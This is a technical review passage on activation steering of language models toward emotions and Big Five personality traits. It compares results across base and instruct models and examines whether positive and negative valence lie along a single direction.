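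Some evidence suggests that Qwen's post-training suppresses unpleasant emotions when nobody asks for them. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) had base and instruct models continue partly written answers and scored the continuations for frustration. The base models were broadly similar. Instruct training reduced frustration in Qwen and in OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, but increased it in Google's Gemma. From neutral starting points, Gemma's instruct model introduced high frustration in 6% of continuations and its base model in 2%, while the Qwen and OLMo instruct models never did. These results show that post-training can raise or lower how readily a model expresses frustration without steering, but not how the models would respond to a steering vector for frustration.

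Experiments with "uncensored" models, which developers have modified to refuse less, give conflicting hints. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) steered a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B toward and away from empathy, and its text stayed coherent both ways. Dolphin, an uncensored model, stopped producing coherent text under strong steering. The paper leaves open whether safety training, architecture or something else made Qwen more robust. Steering away from empathy is not the same as steering toward anger, but it did make Qwen's replies colder.

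Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, found the opposite in preliminary tests. An uncensored variant of Llama 3 8B responded better than the standard model, especially to emotional steering, so they chose it for their study. This would fit the safety explanation if the advantage was larger for unpleasant emotions, but they don't compare the two models by emotion.

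### How emotions respond as steering gets stronger

Testing several steering strengths reveals more about a model's responsiveness than testing only one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, tested several strengths on two instruct models, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from many thousands. Researchers can often match these features to recognisable concepts.

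For each emotion, Wu and colleagues collected words that people associate with its name, such as "joyful" for joy. They found the features that these words activate and combined the most characteristic ones into a steering vector. For fear in Gemma, they kept 45 of 986 features. They then asked the models to write one sentence around each of 400 neutral words, raising the steering strength from 0 to 20 in steps of 5. A classifier scored each sentence for six emotions and for neutrality.

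Without steering, most sentences were neutral, so neither pleasant nor unpleasant emotions started with an advantage. As steering strength increased, the target emotion's score rose steadily for joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness in both models, while scores for the other emotions and for neutrality generally fell. Wu and colleagues also tried emotions that clashed with the situation. Asked about a moving painting, Gemma described "a raw outpouring of the soul", but under anger steering it called the painting an insult to anyone who understands creativity.

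This is good evidence that Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT can be steered toward unpleasant emotions, but weaker evidence about which emotions are easiest. Wu and colleagues tuned the number of features separately for each emotion, so a strength of 10 may push the model by different amounts for joy and anger. The tuning also gives every emotion a better chance of success than one fixed setting would. The journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also reports reliable control of emotional tone in both model families.

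Diallo and colleagues used human raters instead of a classifier. They computed vectors from tens of thousands of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, and added the vectors at every layer of the uncensored Llama model. The model answered 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. Then 190 participants rated the texts from 0 to 7 for each of six emotions and for comprehensibility. The table gives the average rating for the target emotion.

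| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.30 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.46 | 3.81 | 4.63 | 3.83 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.17 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 3.68 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 3.10 |

Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. The raters agreed much less about surprise than about the other emotions, so the texts may not have conveyed it clearly.

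The model leaned toward joy before any steering. At a strength of 0.05, joy also rose the most, by 0.89 points, while disgust and sadness did not move noticeably. At 0.30, joy had gained 2.06 points, less than any of the four unpleasant emotions. But joy had less room to rise, and its gain was 46% of the room available, compared with about 60% for disgust and fear and 40% for sadness and anger. Joy would therefore seem the easiest of the five emotions to steer toward if only the weakest setting were tested, and the hardest if raw gains were compared at 0.30.

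The ranking changes again when coherence is taken into account. At a strength of 0.35, comprehensibility fell from 5.8 to 2.8 for disgust and to 4.1 for fear and anger, whereas the quality of joyful and sad texts declined only slightly. Among settings that keep average comprehensibility at 5 or above, the highest rating is 4.03 for fear, 3.36 for anger and 1.98 for disgust, which had looked like the most steerable emotion. The result for disgust depends on the exact cut-off, since its rating reaches 3.21 at a setting with a comprehensibility of 4.97.

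The number of examples doesn't explain these differences. Diallo and colleagues had 19,440 comments for joy but only 881 for disgust and 814 for fear, the two emotions that rose most.

Human raters also noticed changes in tone that a score for a single emotion would not capture. Under anger steering at the highest strength, the average anger rating was only 3.10, but the joy rating fell from 2.43 to 0.59 and the disgust rating rose from 0.70 to 2.68. The text became more unpleasant even where it didn't sound distinctly angry. The automatic classifier detected less anger than the raters did. Its anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5. Wu and colleagues used the same classifier, so their results for anger may understate the change.

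The emotions that are easiest to steer toward differ again in speech. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) steered a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, and scored its voice against recordings of real emotional speech. Steering toward sadness worked exceptionally well. Anger reached only a quarter of the score that real angry speech receives, and surprise less than a third. Happiness was the strongest competing emotion for both. Random vectors of the same length left the emotions almost unchanged, so steering toward sadness worked because of the vector's direction, not because of a general disturbance to the model.

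In these experiments, each model was consistently harder to steer toward some emotions than others, but the hard emotions were not always unpleasant. Steering toward surprise worked poorly in three of the experiments but well in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where steering toward most unpleasant emotions failed.

### Base and instruct versions of the same model

If preference training makes a model resist unpleasant emotions, steering toward those emotions should affect instruct models less than it affects their base models, relative to steering toward pleasant ones. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered the base and instruct versions of four small models. Jeong scaled each emotion vector to a few percent of the size of the activations, added it at every layer, and measured how much further the activations then moved along that emotion's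 direction.

In each cell of the table, the base model comes first and the instruct model second.

| Model | Hostile | Desperate | Happy | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 18 → 22 | 32 → 49 | 16 → 23 | 17 → 19 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 72 → 100 | 115 → 137 | 136 → 173 | 67 → 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 549 → 563 | 879 → 876 | 528 → 533 | 423 → 438 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 3,752 → 2,410 | 5,767 → 4,932 | 7,591 → 4,363 | 1,337 → 2,733 |

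The instruct models aren't consistently harder to steer toward unpleasant emotions than the base models. In Llama and Gemma-2, the instruct model shifted further than the base model for all four emotions. In Qwen, no shift changed by more than 4%. Only in Gemma-3 did the shift toward hostility fall substantially, by 36%, but the shift toward happiness fell even more, by 43%. Calm was the exception in that model, with a shift that doubled. Hostility declined relative to happiness only in Llama, where the shift toward hostility grew by 22% and the shift toward happiness by 44%. The shift toward desperation, which is also unpleasant, grew by 53% in the same model.

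The figures can't be used to compare models. In Gemma-3, activations for unrelated neutral sentences point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.988, where 1 means identical directions. Jeong attributes much of the variation between models to differences of this kind rather than to stronger emotions.

Comparisons between emotions are risky too, because the starting texts differed. Jeong steered toward hostility and desperation from neutral text, toward happiness from sad text, and toward calm from aggressive text. Each emotion had only one scenario, and the models always chose the most likely next token, so the table doesn't show how much the figures would vary with other prompts. A change of a few percent between base and instruct models could easily be due to the choice of text.

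The most important limitation of Jeong's table is that it measures activations, not writing. Adding a vector to the activations moves them along that vector whatever the model then writes, so some of the movement is automatic. Wang and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations toward anger but saw little anger in its replies. Jeong's table could therefore look the same even if instruction tuning had made a model much less likely to write hostile text.

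Jeong checked the text with the same classifier as Diallo et al. and Wu et al. In 37 of 40 pairs of steered and unsteered texts, the emotion shifted in the expected direction. That rate pools the models and emotions, so it can't show whether instruct models expressed hostility less readily than base models.

The loss of coherence didn't follow a consistent pattern either. Jeong measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. When the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, perplexity rose 125-fold in Llama's base model and 44-fold in its instruct model, but 12-fold in Qwen's base model and 24-fold in its instruct model.

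At strengths of 0.03 and above, the Qwen models also began to insert Chinese words that fit the target emotion, such as the word for "invade" when steered toward hostility. A judge that understands only English could miss the hostility in such a reply and count the reply as resistance to steering.

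## Whether positive and negative are opposite ends of one direction

Steering toward six emotions took six vectors, but steering toward a pleasant or unpleasant tone in general might take only one. Suppose valence is a straight line in a model's activations, with neutral text somewhere in the middle. Let $\mu_{+}$, $\mu_{0}$ and $\mu_{-}$ be the average activations for positive, neutral and negative texts. On a straight line,

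$$\mu_{-}-\mu_{0} = -c\,(\mu_{+}-\mu_{0}), \qquad c>0$$

so subtracting the positive vector would be all that negative steering needs. The positive and negative pushes would also be mirror images at the layer where the researcher makes them. If one still worked better than the other, the difference would have to arise in the later layers, which turn the shifted activations into words.

If the average activations for positive, neutral and negative text don't lie on a line, subtracting the positive vector from neutral text won't lead to the negative average. In a toy model with two activations, one for valence and one for arousal, suppose neutral text averages (0, 0), joyful text (3, 2) and angry text (−3, 2). Subtracting the joy vector from neutral text gives (−3, −2), which is as unpleasant as anger but low in arousal, and so closer to gloom. A judge looking for anger would report that steering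 had failed, even though the activations had moved a long way.

### Evidence for a line and for a bend

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the largest axis of variation among Claude's emotion vectors followed human ratings of pleasantness. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) applied their method to the base and instruct versions of Google's Gemma 2 at three sizes. In all six models, positions on the largest axis correlated with the human ratings at 0.71 to 0.78. Instruction tuning raised the correlation by only 0.06 on average. But the axis accounted for only 27% to 32% of the variation among the emotion vectors, so most of the differences between emotions lie in other directions.

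Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B along a valence axis and found that the tone of the text changed steadily with the steering strength. This supports the idea that positive and negative are opposite ends of one direction, although tone could still change more per unit of steering on one side of neutral than on the other.

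Other evidence suggests that the path from negative to positive bends at neutral. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Benjamin Choi and Melanie Weber measured how easily a classifier could separate each pair of emotions in a model's activations, then drew a map that placed easily separated emotions far apart. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the positive and negative emotions formed the two arms of a V, with neutral near the point where they meet. Psychologists describe a similar V in people, because strongly pleasant and unpleasant feelings both tend to have high arousal. The V is therefore compatible with a valence axis, but going from neutral to joy changes arousal as well as valence, and subtracting the joy vector reverses both, as in the toy model.

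Researchers can also create or hide a bend through their choice of baseline. If they measure both tones from the midpoint of the positive and negative averages, the two vectors are exact opposites whatever the data look like:

$$\mu_{\pm}-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{+}+\mu_{-}) = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

Testing whether positive and negative are opposite directions requires measuring each against a neutral baseline. The choice of baseline can greatly change how similar two directions appear. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), one pain vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion when the baseline for pain included sentences about both. With a common neutral baseline, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

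Researchers also haven't agreed on a single valence direction to add or subtract. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found that the largest axis of variation among the averages for nine emotions was almost perpendicular to the directions that other researchers' contrastive method gives for the same concepts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a valence axis in two open-weight models, but its direction changed with depth, so a vector from one layer may have little effect at another.

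### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* most directly challenges the idea that positive and negative are opposite ends of one direction. Sohan Venkatesh looked for the layers where good and bad news affect a model's reply, testing the small instruct models Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B.

Venkatesh wrote 100 situations about studies, careers and personal life, each in three versions. In one, the user has just been accepted into a dream PhD programme, has just been rejected from it, or has just received an email about it. The third version is the neutral baseline for both kinds of news. He scored the model's lean from its probabilities for the next word:

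$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\log p_j$$

Here $P$ is a list of positive words, such as "congratulations" and "wonderful", and $N$ is a list of negative words. In 69% to 85% of situations, depending on the model, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it relative to the neutral version. The topic was the same in all three versions, so the models were responding to the outcome.

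To find the layers responsible, Venkatesh used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the good news and save its activations at every layer.
2. Run it on the neutral version and record the score.
3. Run the neutral version again, but at one layer replace its activations with the saved ones.
4. Record how much the score changes, then repeat for every other layer.

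If copying a layer's activations from the good-news run makes the model respond to the neutral message as it would to good news, that layer carries information that affects the reply. The choice of tokens also matters, because replacing the activations of every token would reproduce the good-news run from that layer on, whichever layer the experimenter chose.

The effect of good news peaked 53% to 66% of the way through the network, while the effect of bad news peaked at 14% to 27%. Venkatesh concludes that the two are separate processes rather than two ends of one axis. He suggests that words such as "rejected" are easy to detect on their own, whereas a warm reply requires the model to work out what the good outcome means.

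Valence is easy to read early in a model. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that a classifier could separate pain from pleasure perfectly from one model's first layers. Hollowell found a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings using only the list of numbers that Gemma 2 assigns to each token before its first layer runs. But valence can be read early for positive words too, so this doesn't explain why good news would peak later.

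Part of the gap could come from how Venkatesh located the peaks. He describes the peak as the layer with the "maximum patch effect" and the patch effect as the change in score. Good news should raise the score and bad news should lower it, so if he kept the sign, the peak for bad news would be the layer where patching lowered the score least. That could easily be an early layer where patching does almost nothing. It is unclear from his description whether he used the sign or only the size of the change.

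### Subtracting good news

To test steering, Venkatesh then computed a good-news vector as the difference between the good-news and neutral activations at the layer where good news peaked, and scaled it to length one. He added or subtracted ten times this vector on 50 neutral messages, such as one about borrowing a library book.

| Model | Score rose when he added the vector | Score fell when he subtracted it | Average change when he added it |
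|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 70% | +4.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 82% | +3.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% | 84% | +1.13 |

Subtracting the positive vector therefore works as negative steering, but less reliably. Headroom can't explain the difference, because the score has no upper or lower limit. The gap could be chance in Qwen2.5-3B (46 messages against 42), but it is larger in Llama (50 against 35). Either the positive, neutral and negative averages don't lie on a line, or Llama's later layers respond unequally to equal and opposite steering. The percentages also count any change in the right direction, however small, so they don't measure how strongly the model responds.

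The separate bad-news vector had a weak effect in Qwen and an inverted one in Llama, so it did worse than a reversed good-news vector. Venkatesh took it from the last token of the message, at the early layer where bad news peaked. If that token had not picked up the outcome from earlier words by that layer, the vector would contain little about bad news. Inverted vectors are also common for other behaviours. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that difference-of-means vectors had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks.

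A lower score may not mean a more negative tone. Venkatesh's negative words were "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". The first five are flat or neutral, so a model can score lower by becoming less enthusiastic, without becoming sad or hostile. The sixth, "sorry", often expresses sympathy, as in a chat model's usual reply to news of a rejection. The bad-news vector may therefore represent unpleasant subject matter, or the comforting reply it calls for, more than an unpleasant tone.

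Venkatesh checked two other word lists, one with "sadly" and "disappointing" on the negative side. Bad news still lowered the average score in every model. But this check covered only the responses to the messages, not the patching or steering, so subtraction could still just be shifting the models from "wonderful" to "noted".

He tested no base models, so it is unclear whether instruction or preference training produced the difference in depth. Hollowell studied this question by converting the emotion vectors at each layer of the six Gemma 2 models into scores for the 256,000 vocabulary tokens and recording how high each emotion's own word ranked. At the first layer of the two smaller sizes, the median rank was between 1,000 and 1,900 for positive words and between 6,700 and 11,300 for negative ones. At the last layer, negative words ranked slightly higher than positive ones in all six models.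 Positive and negative emotions can therefore differ by depth without instruction tuning.

Hollowell found the reverse of Venkatesh's order, with positive words ahead early and negative words ahead late. Hollowell measured which words a vector resembles, while Venkatesh measured what changes a model's output, so the two results don't contradict each other. But together they make it hard to say that models in general process negative valence first.

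### Equal pushes toward joy and anger

The steering experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* is a cleaner test of pushes in opposite directions. Choi and Weber trained a classifier to tell joy from anger in the activations of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. To steer toward joy, they took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled it to length one and added it at three layers while the model responded to "Write one sentence." To steer toward anger, they subtracted the same vector at the same layers, so the two pushes were equal in size and neither could have come from worse examples than the other.

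They also tried combining two vectors, one from the opposite emotion to neutral and one from neutral to the target. Each of the four conditions produced 20 sentences. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated every sentence from 1 to 10 for coherence and for valence, with 5 as neutral valence.

| Steering | Valence | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
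| Joy, average | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |
| Anger, average | 1.08 | 2.43 |

Llama's sentences were almost as negative as the scale allows when it was steered toward anger, whereas a model that responded weakly to such steering would have produced nearly neutral ones. Measured from 5, direct steering moved valence by 3.9 points toward unpleasant and 2.9 toward pleasant. Choi and Weber did not collect ratings of unsteered sentences, but if Llama's ordinary sentences are mildly pleasant, the true difference between the two shifts is larger.

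Steering failed on reach, which counts only text that stays coherent. Under direct steering toward anger, fewer than half of the words were recognisable English, and about 40% of those were expletives. However, the experiment tested only one strength, so it doesn't show how angry Llama can sound before its text breaks down. Half that strength might have produced readable angry text.

Choi and Weber offer two explanations for the lopsided damage. One is that a straight push from joy toward anger cuts across the gap between the arms of the V, producing combinations of activations that don't occur when the model processes ordinary text. The vectors through neutral were meant to avoid this. They raised the share of recognisable words from 46% to 53% but did not change coherence. This is a weak test of the explanation, because if both vectors are added at the same layer, the later layers receive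 only their sum and the activations never pass through neutral.

The other explanation, which Choi and Weber suggest, is that RLHF may have weakened the model's representations of negative feelings, so that a push of this size moves the activations out of the region that later layers can turn into sentences. They didn't steer a base model, so their experiment doesn't test this. The V itself probably doesn't come from preference training, since the base models Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B have it too.

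A third possibility is that text breaks down sooner when steering takes a model further from its usual way of writing, whether the tone is positive or negative. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), adding a persona's vector damaged coherence at lower strengths, and more steeply, than subtracting it to get a more neutral style. This held for all six personas in both models tested. Chat models write cheerful sentences more often than furious ones, so steering toward anger may take a model much further from familiar text than steering equally hard toward cheerfulness. Testing an equally unusual positive tone, such as manic delight, would help separate the effect of an unusual tone from the effect of a negative one.

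### Detecting a tone is different from controlling it

The direction between joy and anger came from a classifier, and a direction that detects a tone well doesn't necessarily produce it well. This is because a classifier works best when it gives little weight to activations that vary a lot among texts with the same tone, even if tone changes those activations too.

Suppose positive reviews average 2 higher than negative ones on one activation and 1 higher on a second, so the difference of means is (2, 1). Among reviews of the same tone, the first activation has a variance of 16 and the second has a variance of 1. The best classifier divides each difference by that activation's variance, which gives (0.125, 1), so it nearly ignores the first activation. If the activations follow bell curves, this classifier scores a random positive review above a random negative one 79% of the time, compared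 with 67% for the difference of means. But a push along the classifier's direction moves the activations only 55% as far along the difference of means as a push of the same length along that difference.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

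The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects strongly for this variation, as the classifier does in the example. When $\lambda$ is very large, the direction becomes the difference of means.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, with 2,000 restaurant and business reviews for sentiment and a separate dataset for truthfulness. For sentiment, they gave each model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log-odds of positive against negative words. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated neutral sentences by the same amount.

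Different directions worked best for detection and for steering in all three models, for both concepts. The best detectors ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. The best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means.

For sentiment, how much steering strength the detector lost depended on which texts were used. In Sadeghi and Becker's first comparison, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. But the detector used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24. When they used the same texts for both, a direction near the classifier end of the family steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the difference of means. The advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in Llama and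 Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

A direction that identifies negative text almost perfectly but fails to make a model negative may therefore be a poor steering vector. The same problem could have made the joy and anger direction more damaging than necessary, since a poor steering vector disturbs more of the model for the same change in tone. This problem alone can't explain the asymmetry, because Llama stayed fluent when Choi and Weber steered it the other way along the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered only toward positive sentiment, so whether steering with a detector worsens results more for negative sentiment remains untested.

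## Personality traits: neuroticism, antagonism and carelessness

A personality trait is a tendency that shows up across many situations, while an emotion can pass in a minute. Most researchers who steer language models toward traits use the Big Five, which describes personality on five scales. Psychologists found these scales by looking for self-descriptions that tend to go together in the same people.

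| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive, curious | conventional, fond of routine |
| Conscientiousness | organised, dependable | careless |
| Extraversion | outgoing | solitary |
| Agreeableness | compassionate, trusting | antagonistic, self-interested |
| Neuroticism | nervous, easily upset | calm |

Three of these poles are socially undesirable: high neuroticism, low agreeableness (antagonism) and low conscientiousness (carelessness). Only neuroticism consists mainly of unpleasant feelings. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a heightened tendency toward anxiety, worry, tension and irritability, and a standard questionnaire measures it with statements such as "I often feel blue". Antagonism often sounds hostile, but a selfish person can be cheerful. Carelessness has no particular mood. If models resist unpleasant tones, neuroticism should be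 the hardest trait to raise. If they resist undesirable behaviour in general, antagonism and carelessness should also be hard to raise.

### Asking a model to be neurotic

Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, tested a prompt called Big5-Scaler, which defines a trait, describes how it shows in behaviour and gives the model a score for it, such as 100 out of 100. They compared it with three older prompts on Alpaca 7B, an early instruct model from Stanford. With each prompt, they told the model to show one trait as strongly as possible, then gave it a 1,000-item personality questionnaire. The table gives the average score for the requested trait, on a scale from 1 to 5.

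| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 3.61 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.01 |
| "You are a/an X person" | 3.17 | 3.19 | 2.85 | 3.11 | 2.83 |
| Three words for the trait | 3.53 | 3.12 | 3.03 | 3.33 | 2.69 |
| P², a generated description | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| Big5-Scaler, simplest version | 4.26 | 4.19 | 4.37 | 4.03 | 2.73 |

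Big5-Scaler raised every trait except neuroticism, which fell. Two versions of Big5-Scaler with more detail did slightly worse, at 2.66 and 2.60. Cho and Cheong suggest that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger.

That explanation fits Alpaca badly. Stanford made the model by instruction tuning alone, without preference training or separate safety training, though Alpaca may have picked up some restraint from its training examples, which came from a preference-trained OpenAI model. Resistance also doesn't explain the drop in scores, because a model that ignored the request would have stayed near 3.01. The three older prompts lowered nearly all the traits they were meant to raise, so part of the drop may come from how Alpaca answers questionnaires once given a persona.

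Newer models did much better. Cho and Cheong varied the requested score for one trait from 0 to 90 in Llama 3 8B, a Mistral model and Microsoft's Phi-4, while holding the other four traits at 50. The correlation between the requested neuroticism and the questionnaire result ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model, prompt and questionnaire. For openness in Llama, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.89. The models could still have fallen short of the strongest neuroticism, because a high correlation shows that neuroticism rose in step with the request but not how far it rose.

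The results are less favourable for written answers. Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, gave four chat models a trait description and a score from 1 to 5, then asked them about their preferences and outlook. Neuroticism was the hardest trait to simulate. GPT-4o, as judge, found no sign of it in nearly half the texts, and most of the models sounded calm even when the prompt asked for high neuroticism. This bias towards calm was strong in Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B, moderate in GPT-3.5 Turbo and slight in GPT-4o. Mixtral had separated high from low neuroticism well on a questionnaire, so it could answer questions about itself as a neurotic person would without writing like one.

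But the judge was also least accurate on neuroticism. On a scale from −2 to +2, its scores differed from those of human annotators by an average of 1.77 points for neuroticism and 0.44 for openness. The annotators themselves agreed least about neuroticism. In *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), 27 models that process images as well as text also recognised neuroticism less accurately than any other Big Five trait, at 37.7% compared with 49.2% for openness. Worry is partly private, and a question about someone's preferences may give them no reason to show it. The judge probably failed to detect some of the neuroticism in Molchanova and colleagues' experiment, and some of the questions may not have brought it out.

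### Resistance in both directions

In *Not Neurotic Enough!* (2026), Sheta steered small Llama instruct models toward the high and low poles of all five traits by changing their activations. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to shift in either direction. Adding a difference-of-means vector was the only method that reliably raised and lowered every trait. Steering with a classifier's direction and removing the trait's direction from the activations had at best partial success. Since the vectors moved neuroticism both ways, it must have moved less than the other traits, or less consistently across methods.

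If valence explains how hard these models are to steer, they should be hard to make nervous and easy to make calm. Resistance to becoming calmer is evidence against this explanation unless the models were already about as calm as they could be, which is plausible. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge score unsteered answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The answers averaged 13 out of 100 for nervousness and 96 for calm. A model that starts with those scores has little room to become calmer, and valence could still explain why it resists becoming nervous.

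However, a ceiling should likewise have made agreeableness hard to raise. The same Qwen model started at 91 for compassion, and in the IBM benchmark Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 0.98 out of 1 for agreeableness. Yet agreeableness was one of the two traits that responded best in Sheta's experiment. The floor explanation works only if the small Llama models had more room to become agreeable than to become calm. Prompting a model to be anxious and then steering it toward calm would test this directly. If the steering worked, the earlier failure was due to the floor.

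A weak vector or an insensitive judge would also produce small effects in both directions, regardless of valence. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared models' task scores under high and low settings of each trait. The gap averaged 12.0% for openness and 4.0% for neuroticism, and its direction was also least consistent for neuroticism. These results fit a weak vector, but neuroticism may also matter less for those tasks.

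Low agreeableness was not among the hardest poles to reach, which also counts against the broader idea that models are hard to steer toward anything undesirable.

### Near-maximum scores for undesirable poles

Feng and colleagues found almost no resistance in a somewhat larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the persona-vector recipe to compute a separate vector for each of the ten poles, so they could steer toward one pole without subtracting the vector for the other. They then steered the model while it answered about 90 questions per trait, each describing a situation. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer showed the intended pole, from 1 to 5.

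| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive, 4.91 | consistent, 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | dependable, 4.46 | careless, 4.80 |
| Extraversion | outgoing, 4.80 | solitary, 4.65 |
| Agreeableness | compassionate, 4.94 | antagonistic, 4.75 |
| Neuroticism | nervous, 4.90 | calm, 4.89 |

The lowest score is for a desirable pole. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which the model was already so dependable that steering could add little. That would explain a small gain from steering but not a low final score, because a model that starts near the top should also finish near the top. Their evidence for the high starting point also comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 93.5 out of 100. Four other methods, including fine-tuning, gave almost the same total for conscientiousness in Llama, so it is more likely that the questions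 or the judge make it hard for any answer to earn full marks for dependability.

Feng and colleagues also compared their vectors with six other methods. In this comparison, each trait's score, out of 10, is the sum of the scores for its two poles.

| Method | Neuroticism | Average of the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing selected neurons | 9.92 | 9.43 |
| PERSONA vectors | 9.79 | 9.60 |
| P², a generated description | 9.54 | 9.43 |
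| Fine-tuning | 9.42 | 9.61 |
| ActAdd, an earlier vector method | 8.90 | 8.20 |
| Prompt with a single adjective | 7.18 | 8.39 |
| Changing selected attention heads | 6.98 | 6.93 |

Because neither pole can score above 5, a total of 9.79 means that both nervous and calm scored at least 4.79. Only fine-tuning and the single-adjective prompt did worse on neuroticism than on the average trait. The adjective prompt's total doesn't show which pole was weak. A more detailed table in the paper lists 4.77 for each pole under this prompt, but these add up to 9.54, which is P²'s total, and the variances for the other four traits also match P²'s. That row probably belongs to P². If so, the adjective prompt did have weak control over neuroticism.

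These scores come with no baseline for the unsteered Llama model, so they can't show how responsive it was to steering. They also don't measure coherence, so the answers may not have read well. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) tested vectors of this kind on the same model in conversations between two steered agents. Judges could tell which agent had more of a given trait 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they rated the naturalness of the dialogue at 2.6 out of 100. Human raters gave it 20, compared with 74 when a prompt was used instead. Cho and colleagues steered all five traits at once, so the vectors may have done less damage in Feng and colleagues' test, but the text that scored 4.90 for nervousness could still read badly.

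### What happened in Qwen

Feng and colleagues tested several steering strengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues' vectors for unpleasant emotions almost always failed in the same model.

| Pole | Vector subtracted | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
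| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

Dependability and calm showed a ceiling effect, since both started above 93 and barely moved. Among the undesirable traits, carelessness and nervousness reached 96 or more, while self-interest stayed low. At steering strength 1, self-interest rose by 4.9 points and compassion by 5.1, but compassion used 55% of its remaining room to rise and self-interest only 5%. Judges from Anthropic and Google gave almost the same scores as GPT-4.1-mini, so a quirk of one judge doesn't explain these results.

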